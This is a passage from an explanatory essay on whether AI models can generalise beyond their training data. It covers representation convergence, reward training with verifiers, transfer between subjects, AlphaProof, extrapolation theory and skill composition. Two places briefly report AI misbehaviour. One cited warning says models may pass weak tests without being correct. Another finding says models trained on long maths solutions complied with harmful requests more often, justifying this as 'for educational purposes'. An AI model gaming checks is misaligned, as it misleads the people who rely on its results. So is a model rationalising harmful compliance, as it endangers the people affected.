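A possible objection to the claim about sources is that models trained on different data may develop similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that what people observe is an imperfect copy of a deeper reality. On this view, a photograph of a beach and a written description of it are both partial records of the same scene, and a model that gets good enough at predicting either one would have to represent the scene itself.

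Comparing two networks directly is difficult because each represents an input as its own long list of numbers. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Given n pictures with captions, an image model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each pair i, one finds the k pictures whose representations are closest to that picture's, A(i), and the k captions closest to that caption's, B(i). The score is the average share they have in common:

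overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 10 and the image model places a picture of a heron closest to ten other pictures, mostly of water birds. If three of their captions are also among the ten closest to the heron's caption, the overlap for that pair is 0.3. With 1,000 pairs, two unrelated models would have an expected overlap of about 0.01 by chance.

Huh and colleagues found that larger image and language models were more alike by this measure than smaller ones. The highest score was about 0.16, far above chance but well below the maximum of 1. It is unclear how much of the gap is noise and how much reflects real differences between the models.

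Later work has questioned both the measurement and what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with this measure of shared neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains the criticism that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, so some of the apparent agreement may be spurious. A simple check is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then measure how much agreement remains.

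Even real agreement between models would not prove that they had found a deeper reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models organise meanings in similar ways but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues partly that the shared target Huh and colleagues describe, a probability distribution over events in the world, is not itself a representation, so it is unclear how a model's representations could converge on it. A simpler explanation for some of the similarity is that people take the photographs and write the text, and they choose similar subjects for both, so the two sources reflect the same human interests as well as the same physical world.

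The hypothesis is hardest to apply where sources differ most. This test cannot compare a Go program with a protein model because they have no inputs in common. There is also little reason to expect Go positions to contain information about how proteins fold. Even models with similar representations can have different abilities. If an image model and a language model represented exactly the same scenes as similar, the image model would still need training on text before it could describe one.

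## Experiments with rewards for checked answers

A language model can be trained on automata and bracket strings before it learns from text, and on problems with checkable answers afterwards. In this later training, a verifier checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, and the model is rewarded for correct ones. Much of the skill of OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models comes from this kind of training. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new or only brings out abilities acquired in pretraining. If it only brings out existing abilities, then what reasoning models can do comes mostly from human text.

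### How a verifier trains a model

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model writes several answers to one question, and a verifier gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and moves on to another question.

Many of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question:

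Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. A positive Aᵢ raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The steps that led to a right answer become more likely, even though the verifier checked only the result.

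If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. With 64 attempts, a success rate of 1 in 100 gives at least one success 47% of the time, but a rate of 1 in a million gives one only 0.006% of the time. At the lower rate, a developer would need about 16,000 sets of 64 attempts to expect one success.

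AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game it finished had a winner. Random tokens almost never form a correct proof, so a language model's first successes have to come from what it learned from text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that a verifier's rewards are often less noisy than human ratings, but that successes may be rare and hard to find.

Different subjects need different verifiers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used three kinds in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a stored one. For programming, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. For science, where a right answer can take many forms, a small language model judged whether the answer agreed with a reference. All three can make mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic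 AI* (2026) warns that a model may find solutions that pass without being correct, for example by exploiting weak tests.

### When the base model gets many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether verifier training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and when k is large it roughly measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

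In an invented example with ten problems, a base model solves each one with probability 0.1 per attempt. After training, it solves six of them with probability 0.8 and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 48%. But the two models' pass@k curves cross by nine attempts, when the base model leads by 61% to 60%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves almost all ten problems, while the trained model still solves only six.

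Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with few attempts per problem but worse with many, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a test of mathematical and scientific problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256). The base model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' answers.

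More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so the researchers read the models' reasoning on problems the models rarely solved. In a test of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so luck explains little of the result.

The choice of algorithm made almost no difference. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods by how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. On one test, the gap ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k they tested. They concluded that imitation can bring in new ways of reasoning and that current verifier training does not. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason largely through verifier training, so its solutions may contain methods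 it learned that way.

Cheng and colleagues cite further evidence that the models already had these abilities. In some experiments, rewards given at random, or even for wrong answers, improved models' mathematics, although such rewards contain no information about mathematics. However, the effect was strong mainly in Alibaba's Qwen models and much weaker in others. Most experiments in this section also used Qwen models, so their results may not all apply to other families.

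Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts, although they kept to numbers of attempts that are feasible for a laboratory. A base model that succeeds once in 256 tries is also little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Verifier training can make a model succeed reliably where it rarely did before, even if it adds no new abilities.

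### Longer training and new combinations

When Cheng and colleagues tested models on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the curves for the base and trained models crossed at 64 attempts for models with 7 billion weights. With 32 billion weights, the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On logic puzzles that ask who lives in which house, trained models of both sizes could solve puzzles that their base models could not. This is probably because such puzzles are rarer than mathematics in pretraining text, so the models had more left to learn in later training.

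In ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, researchers used rewards to train a small model on a wide mix of problems for much longer than usual. According to Cheng and colleagues, the trained model found strategies that the base model did not produce even when sampled many times, particularly in areas where the base model was weak. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result.

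Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that new abilities can come from combining old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle longer lists of numbers and to build expressions with structures absent from training.

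Training on skills separately is much less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at individual mathematical skills but could seldom combine two of them, and accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The transformers trained on lines and waves similarly failed to predict the sum of the two, and in both cases the training data has to include some combined examples.

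*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before it received any rewards. TheSI experiments used an invented arithmetic of eleven numbers with shuffled names, so that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One strategy was to work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, and the other was to work backwards, which suits the second.

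The researchers taught models one or both strategies with worked examples of two to five steps, then used rewards on problems of six to nine steps. Before the reward phase, all the models solved about 80% of the shorter problems. During it, accuracy on the longer problems levelled off at about 60% for models taught only the forward strategy and about 50% for those taught only the backward strategy. Models taught both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which strategy suited which problem. Rewards also made the existing strategies more reliable, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new ones emerge. Their runs lasted at most 1,000 training steps, so the results do not rule out ProRL's claim about longer training.

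### Varying each phase of training

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text the Qwen models learned from, which makes it hard to say whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with rewards on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

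On problems within the pretraining range, rewards raised pass@1 but not pass@128, similar to what Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, the result depended on which problems the model practised. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The model had little to learn from problems that were too easy, and it succeeded too rarely on those that were too hard.

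A second experiment varied the pretraining data. The models were pretrained on long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only on two-operation problems in another. When the second setting was missing from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it, later rewards did not teach the models to solve long problems there. When it made up 1%, rewards taught them to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations.

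The researchers also tested *mid-training*, a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts text chosen to resemble the later problems. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

These results largely reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining text covers heavily, while several of their critics used unusual puzzles. The results also suggest revising the ceiling claim to say that pretraining data limit which problems a model can begin to learn from, but that training with rewards can then teach it to solve problems somewhat harder than any in those data. However, the evidence comes from tiny models and one family of arithmetic problems, and solving a longer problem of a familiar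 kind is a modest advance.

### How far the gains spread

Cheng and colleagues measured transfer between six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation, in which the model works out what a program would do without running it. They trained one model per area, each on 3,000 problems, and another on all 18,000.

The model's performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other areas, but its performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless it was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three areas well, so almost any training brought out abilities the model already had. Training on a mix of areas worked about as well in each area as training on that area alone, or better, so the areas seldom interfered with one another.

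Comparing finished models shows how narrow the gains can be. On the puzzles about houses, three earlier models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less, while a model trained from the same base on all six areas, including such puzzles, scored 39%. Within mathematics, training on harder problems raised accuracy on AIME from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered accuracy on a fairly easy programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

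In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not become better at other things. The training method seemed to matter most, so they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights in different ways on the same mathematics problems. One version imitated a larger model's solutions, while another wrote its own and received rewards for right answers.

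| Test | Base model | Imitation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Imitation and rewards both taught the model mathematics, but only rewards improved its other abilities. The researchers found that rewards had changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation had, which may be why the model trained with rewards forgot less. Both methods used the same problems, but the training signal came from another model's text in imitation and from an automatic check in the reward method. The result therefore contradicts the claim that the source of training data alone determines how general a model's abilities are only if "source" refers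 to the problems and not to the training signal.

Later work complicates the comparison. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only by imitation, on about 20,000 mathematics solutions whose final answers a program had checked. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-weight model showed the same poor transfer that Huan and colleagues had reported. After eight passes, it had improved in many areas. Its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. Scores in several areas fell before they rose, so a shorter experiment would have been misleading.

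A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on the same data with the same schedule, improved slightly or got worse on every test, including mathematics. Ren and colleagues think it copied the length and appearance of the solutions without learning the methods in them. The usefulness of a dataset therefore depends on the model trained on it, as it did in the regression experiments.

Part of what transferred was a way of working. When Ren and colleagues trained the larger model on solutions to Countdown, which contain a lot of trial, error and checking but only simple arithmetic, its AIME score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. After training on long mathematics solutions, models also complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes".

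Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with rewards on the same problems. With the same number of updates, imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, although the two methods used different amounts of computation. Neither method is clearly better at producing general abilities.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines text, a proof checker and generated problems. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, so a wrong argument that happens to reach the right conclusion earns no reward.

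The system's network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from human-written Lean proofs, which gave it a reasonable chance of finding some proofs at the start. But few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of formal statements, often with several versions of the same problem. Some translations were wrong, but even a wrong translation is usually a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

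A search program similar to AlphaZero's then tried sequences of proof steps. When Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the system added it to its training data, and the improved network could attempt harder statements. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original. The variations bring practice closer to what the system can already do, as the problems with 11 to 14 operations did for Zhang and colleagues' small models.

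At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, far longer than contestants get. With a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language.

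AlphaProof depended on text for its translated problems and its first successes, and on Lean to check which of its proofs were valid.

### Subjects with no automatic check

No program can confirm that an essay is well written or that advice is wise, so developers have tried several substitutes for such a check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria that a model can score one at a time. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) derives rewards from reference texts, and notes that earlier attempts to use language models as verifiers had tested only answers of about ten words. The most established substitute is still a reward model trained on human preferences.

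Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared a verifier with a reward model. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts at a time, and varied the subject of the prompts separately from the kind of reward. The last two columns of the table show how often another AI model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a standard competitor.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AIME 2024–2026 | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
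|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on conversation improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model had no correct answers to compare with. The verifier had a clear advantage only on the difficult AIME problems. Most of the gain in mathematics also appeared with only 1,000 prompts. This fits the view that such training mostly brings out abilities gained in pretraining, at least in a subject that the pretraining text covers well. Yin and colleagues raise another possibility, that the reward model can itself recognise good reasoning. It is also a language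 model, and twice the size of the model being trained.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Training on mathematics improved conversation scores, but they levelled off far below those of the model trained on conversation. A model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, did no better.

The AI judge may share some of the reward model's biases, which would exaggerate the advantage of training on conversation. Longer answers and heavier formatting do not explain this advantage, because the conversation-trained model still scored higher, by 77.0% to 62.8%, on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for both. The reward model's standards came from human preferences, so the extra improvement in conversation depended on human judgement.

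## What theory says about interpolation and generality

The experiments so far tested particular networks, but a theoretical result might settle, for all networks, whether a system that blends known examples could be general. Neural networks do more than interpolate in the strict sense of the word, contrary to a common criticism.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), whose hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) lies inside, because it equals half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others, so predicting there is interpolation. The point (3, 3) lies outside, so predicting there is extrapolation, even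 though each coordinate is within the range of the training data and only their combination is new.

Inputs with more coordinates offer more ways to form a new combination, and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 of them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun used a result about points scattered uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about

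2^(d/2) / d

For d = 20, this minimum is 1,024/20, or about 51 points, though this figure is only a rough illustration because the result concerns the limit of large d. For d = 100, the minimum is about 10¹³. It grows this quickly because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, only about 0.003% of the volume is within nine-tenths of the radius from the centre. New points therefore land near the surface, where the hull rarely reaches.

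The researchers also tested real images, because photographs do not fill a ball uniformly. They turned about a million ImageNet training pictures and 100,000 test pictures into lists of 512 numbers, then kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table shows the share of test pictures that fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Source of the 512 numbers | 10 kept | 20 kept | 30 kept |
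|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection of the pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| Untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Keeping more numbers cannot raise these shares, because a point inside the hull when all the numbers are kept is also inside it when only some are. A trained image model therefore extrapolates on almost every picture it classifies correctly, and its accuracy cannot depend on pictures falling inside the hull.

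Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the strict definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises, which does not refute the looser criticism. The strict definition counts nearly every input as extrapolation, so it cannot separate easy cases from hard ones. By that definition, a model extrapolates when it labels an ordinary photograph of a cat after seeing thousands like it, and also when it labels a copy of a training photograph with one pixel slightly brighter than in any training photograph.

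### Interpolating along a curved surface

The usual reply is to measure "between" differently. Suppose the training points lie on a circle, one every ten degrees. A new point at 15° is outside the polygon that the others form, so predicting its value counts as extrapolation. Along the circle, though, it lies between its neighbours at 10° and 20°, and a learner that has learned that the points lie on a circle can interpolate between the two.

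The circle is a simple *manifold*, a curve or surface inside a larger space. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as photographs lie close to a manifold with far fewer dimensions than a photograph has pixels. Balestriero and colleagues found that a manifold's low dimension does not make new points more likely to fall inside the convex hull. That likelihood depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole manifold, which for the circle is a plane. But this finding does not answer the reply, which is based on distance along the manifold.

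Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks that Chollet's view and the reply to it are probably both right. On Freeborn's account, training unfolds the manifold until simple blending works along it. Chollet objects that a network then does well where training examples lie close together on the manifold but has little to guide it elsewhere. As with his lookup table, more data would extend the area the network covers but would not help it learn a new area faster.

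The way networks compute partly supports the charge. Freeborn explains that a network built from the units used in AlexNet divides the space of possible inputs into many regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. These formulas can closely fit a complicated curve where there are data. Beyond the last data point, the outermost formula continues in a straight line, whatever the true curve does.

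He also describes an experiment by Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, who trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. The network handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so "copy the last digit" and "always write 0 at the end" fit the training data equally well.

How serious the charge is depends on what the manifold contains. If the training text covers enough methods of proof, interpolating along its manifold might include applying a known method to an unfamiliar theorem. The transformers that learned ridge regression did something similar on a small scale, since one formula let them solve tasks with coefficients absent from their training data.

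The charge is also hard to test. Nobody can map the manifold of human text independently of the models that learn it, so a critic can always say that any problem a model solves must have been on that manifold. The charge is testable only if someone decides beforehand which problems are far from the training data. Chollet's ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, are an attempt to do this. A high score is evidence against his view only to the extent that developers have not trained the model on many similar puzzles.

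### Generalising into a new dimension

Ord divides the points outside the convex hull into two kinds. He uses *extrapolation* for points reached by continuing in directions along which the data already vary, and *hyperpolation* for points in a direction along which the data do not vary. If every measurement comes from one straight line across a field, predicting further along the line is extrapolation and predicting anywhere else in the field is hyperpolation.

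This sounds impossible, but Ord gives an example in which the data suggest an answer. Suppose that precise measurements along a line fit the curve

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 looks arbitrary. But 400 is 20², and √(x² + y²) is the distance of a point from the centre of a plane. The curve is therefore what one would see on the line y = 20 if the whole surface were

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

This is a pattern of circular ripples, like those from a pebble dropped in a pool, and its formula needs no unexplained constant. Another way to fill the plane is to assume that the new direction makes no difference. That gives a height of 0.41 at the centre, the same as on the line at x = 0, whereas the ripple formula gives 1. Both fit every measurement, and the case for the ripples is that they are simpler.

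The line provides clues about the plane because it crosses the ripples at many distances from the centre. Data that never crossed the larger pattern would not provide such clues.

Ord thought that AI systems were poor at hyperpolation and that this limited their creativity. He was writing about the systems of 2024, and his evidence was that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, so that evidence no longer holds. A new theorem does not refute his claim, though, because its proof may only combine familiar techniques.

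Ord's strict definition has the opposite problem to the convex hull. A million varied photographs differ at least slightly in almost every direction, so predictions about new photographs would almost never count as hyperpolation. He therefore suggests measuring directions from a curved manifold instead, but it is again hard to say where the manifold is. He also asks whether a few examples just off the original line would make much difference, which experiments could test.

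Even so, hyperpolation offers a more definite test than Chollet's criticism does. Ord asks whether any existing network could reconstruct the ripples from the line. A researcher could generate many surfaces that are simpler than their slices, train a network on one slice of each, and measure its errors at increasing distances from the slice. The scoring would have to accept more than one answer, since ripples centred on the other side of the line fit equally well. For a language model, the surfaces would also have to be new, because its training data may include descriptions of ripples.

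A network that passed might still have learned the skill by interpolation. Ord points out that some video generators can take a single photograph and predict the next few seconds, which is hyperpolation into time. They can do it because they were trained on many clips, each showing how an opening image continued, so the task is familiar even though time is a dimension the photograph lacks. The same performance can therefore count as hyperpolation if a data point is a pixel, or as interpolation if a data point is a whole problem.

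Ord notes that evolution can also move life far from its starting point without any prediction of what will work, because mutations change DNA in small random steps and the environment tests each resulting organism. Training with a verifier has a similar structure, which may be why it can take a model beyond its examples even if the model generalises only a short way at each step.

### What theory can guarantee about distant tasks

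Learning theory offers a more precise way to connect distance from the training data with performance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one distribution of examples, the source, and then face another, the target. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of their result that holds with high probability:

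target error ≤ e + 2C · √(V/n) + D + d

- e is the lowest error that any rule available to the learner could achieve on the source.
- 2C · √(V/n) allows for limited data. V measures how flexible the set of available rules is, n is the number of source examples, and C is a constant.
- D is the average difference between the right answers for the source and the right answers for the target, given the same inputs.
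- d is the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. It is 0 if every kind of input is equally common in both, and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

If these terms are 2%, 1%, 3% and 10%, the classifier's error on the target is at most 16%. More source data reduces only the second term, because the other three depend on the available rules and on how closely the source resembles the target.

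When source and target have no inputs in common, d is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing, but the classifier can still succeed. Suppose it has to classify objects by whether they are taller than 5 centimetres. All its training objects are less than 1 centimetre wide, and all its test objects are more than 2 centimetres wide. Here d is 1, but a classifier that has learned to use only height will be right every time.

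The main version of the bound in Ben-David and colleagues' paper replaces d with a distance that counts a difference between the two sets of inputs only if it matters for the available rules. It also replaces D with the combined error of the best single rule for both tasks. This can give a useful guarantee for simple classifiers, but the rules available to a large network are so flexible that the distance may still be close to its maximum.

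The bound helps explain the breadth of language models. Text from the whole web resembles many written tasks, so the distance to each is smaller than it would be from, say, a collection of court rulings. The bound doesn't explain success on tasks that resemble nothing in the text without a further assumption about what stays the same when the inputs change.

*Risk extrapolation* is a method meant to find such constants by comparing several training sets. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) demonstrates it on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where colour predicts a digit's label better than shape does, but not equally well in every training set. Suppose colour gives the wrong label 10% of the time in one training set and 20% in another, while shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. Ordinary training favours colour, but if the trend continues, colour could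 be wrong 30% of the time in a third set and 90% in a set where the link has reversed. Risk extrapolation penalises differences in error between the training sets, which pushes the network towards shape. The network then does slightly worse in training but much better after the reversal.

This gives a theoretical reason why the variety of training data can matter more than the amount. A second training set can reveal that the link between colour and label is unreliable, which a single set might never do, however large it is. The method still protects only against the kinds of change that already appear between the training sets.

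#### No free lunch

A better-known result, David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples, seems to rule out general learning. Wolpert proved that if every possible rule linking inputs to answers is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well, on average, on inputs they have not seen.

Suppose an unknown rule labels each of the eight three-digit binary numbers yes or no, and a learner sees six of the labels. The other two could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, and all four combinations fit the six examples. If the four are equally likely, any method of guessing will get half of the unseen labels right on average.

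The theorem rules out a learner that outperforms all others on every possible problem. It also counts against the claim that generality depends only on the data source, because training examples alone do not determine the answers to new cases. The learner has to favor some rules over others, and which ones it favors depends on its design and training method.

Wolpert's theorem allows for a system that is general in the ordinary sense. Almost all of the rules in his average are patternless lists of answers. For 20-digit binary numbers, there are 2^1,048,576 possible yes-or-no rules, and programs shorter than 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2^1,000 of them. Problems that interest people come disproportionately from this tiny fraction, since physical laws, grammar and arithmetic all have short descriptions compared with the cases they cover. A learner that prefers simple rules can do well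 on all of these problems, but it does poorly on random lists, which nobody needs to predict. The theorem applies equally to people, who still learn many kinds of things.

### New combinations of known skills

Blending examples might also produce breadth by combining skills. If a model knows 1,000 skills, there are

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24 ≈ 41 billion

ways to choose four of them. A model that can use most of these combinations, the argument goes, cannot have seen them all.

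The count alone does not prove this for current models. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, more than three for every combination of four skills. A passage that uses ten skills also contains 210 such combinations. The argument is stronger for larger combinations, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight skills from 1,000. Many skills are also rare, so even a huge training set will lack most combinations of them.

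Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, gave the argument a mathematical form, using an example with 10,000 skills taken eight at a time. Their theory makes three main assumptions:

- Understanding any passage takes a certain number of skills, and these are a random selection from the full list.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and its errors on them closely follow its excess loss, the part of the loss that does not come from the natural unpredictability of language.
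- Excess loss falls with scale at the rate seen in past experiments, roughly halving when the model and its training text both become ten times larger.

Random selection means that a model with a low overall error rate cannot have a high error rate across a large group of skills. As a simplified example, suppose that a model misunderstands 5% of passages and that every combination of skills is equally common. At most a tenth of the combinations can then have an error rate of 50% or more, because a tenth at 50% would account for all the errors.

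If a model becomes ten times larger and its excess loss halves, two test passages joined together contain about as many errors as a single passage did before, but use twice as many skills. The calculation that guaranteed a certain performance on single skills for the smaller model therefore guarantees the same performance on pairs of skills for the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and most of the larger sets need never have appeared in training.

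Arora and Goyal assume that larger models do better on new text, as past models have, and derive what this implies about skills. They do not explain how a network combines skills, and they limit their guarantee to text of the same kind as the training data. Even for such text, the assumption that skills mix randomly may fail, since some skills rarely occur together in human writing. The assumption clearly failed for the transformers that learned lines and waves separately and could not predict their sum.

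Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test of this idea in *Skill-Mix*. A program picks several language skills and an unusual topic at random, and the model has to write a few sentences that use them all. One task was to write about duelling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and a fact of everyday physics. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average for a task with four skills. Most other models of the time struggled with three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated, from how often the skills and topics appear in ordinary text, that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers used a combination absent from its training data.

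OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so outsiders could not check the estimate directly. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes a more controlled design, in which researchers fine-tune a model on passages that combine some skills and then test it on skills left out of those passages. The model's pretraining data will still have included examples of the individual skills.

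If a model can recombine skills, a fixed collection of text could support a vast number of abilities that nobody demonstrated in it, far more than the idea of "blending" suggests. But each ability would be built from skills that the text contains, so the source would still set a limit.

### How self-play can teach anything

Self-play seems to break even this limit, because AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and ended with superhuman skill. Information theory makes this puzzling. Claude Shannon's measure of information depends on how uncertain an outcome is, and processing cannot increase it. If Y is the result of processing data X, then Y contains no more information about anything in the world, W, than X did:

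I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

By this measure, AlphaZero's games contain no information beyond the rules, the learning program and the random numbers used in training. The same reasoning suggests that artificial training data are worthless.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the puzzle arises because the classical theory does not account for limits on computing power. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited time could work it out and would learn nothing from watching games. No real player can search so many positions. Patterns that summarise the results of a long search are therefore new and useful to a learner with limited computing power.

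Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that such a learner can extract from data. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, and the second measures what still looks random.

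A hypothetical dataset takes a million bits to store. A 20,000-bit program predicts it well enough to leave only 700,000 bits to store, for a total of 720,000. A 200,000-bit program leaves 650,000, for a total of 850,000. If these are the only two candidates, the dataset's epiplexity is 20,000 bits, the length of the program with the smaller total. Random noise has almost no epiplexity because no program helps predict it, and a repeating pattern has little because a very short program is enough to predict it.

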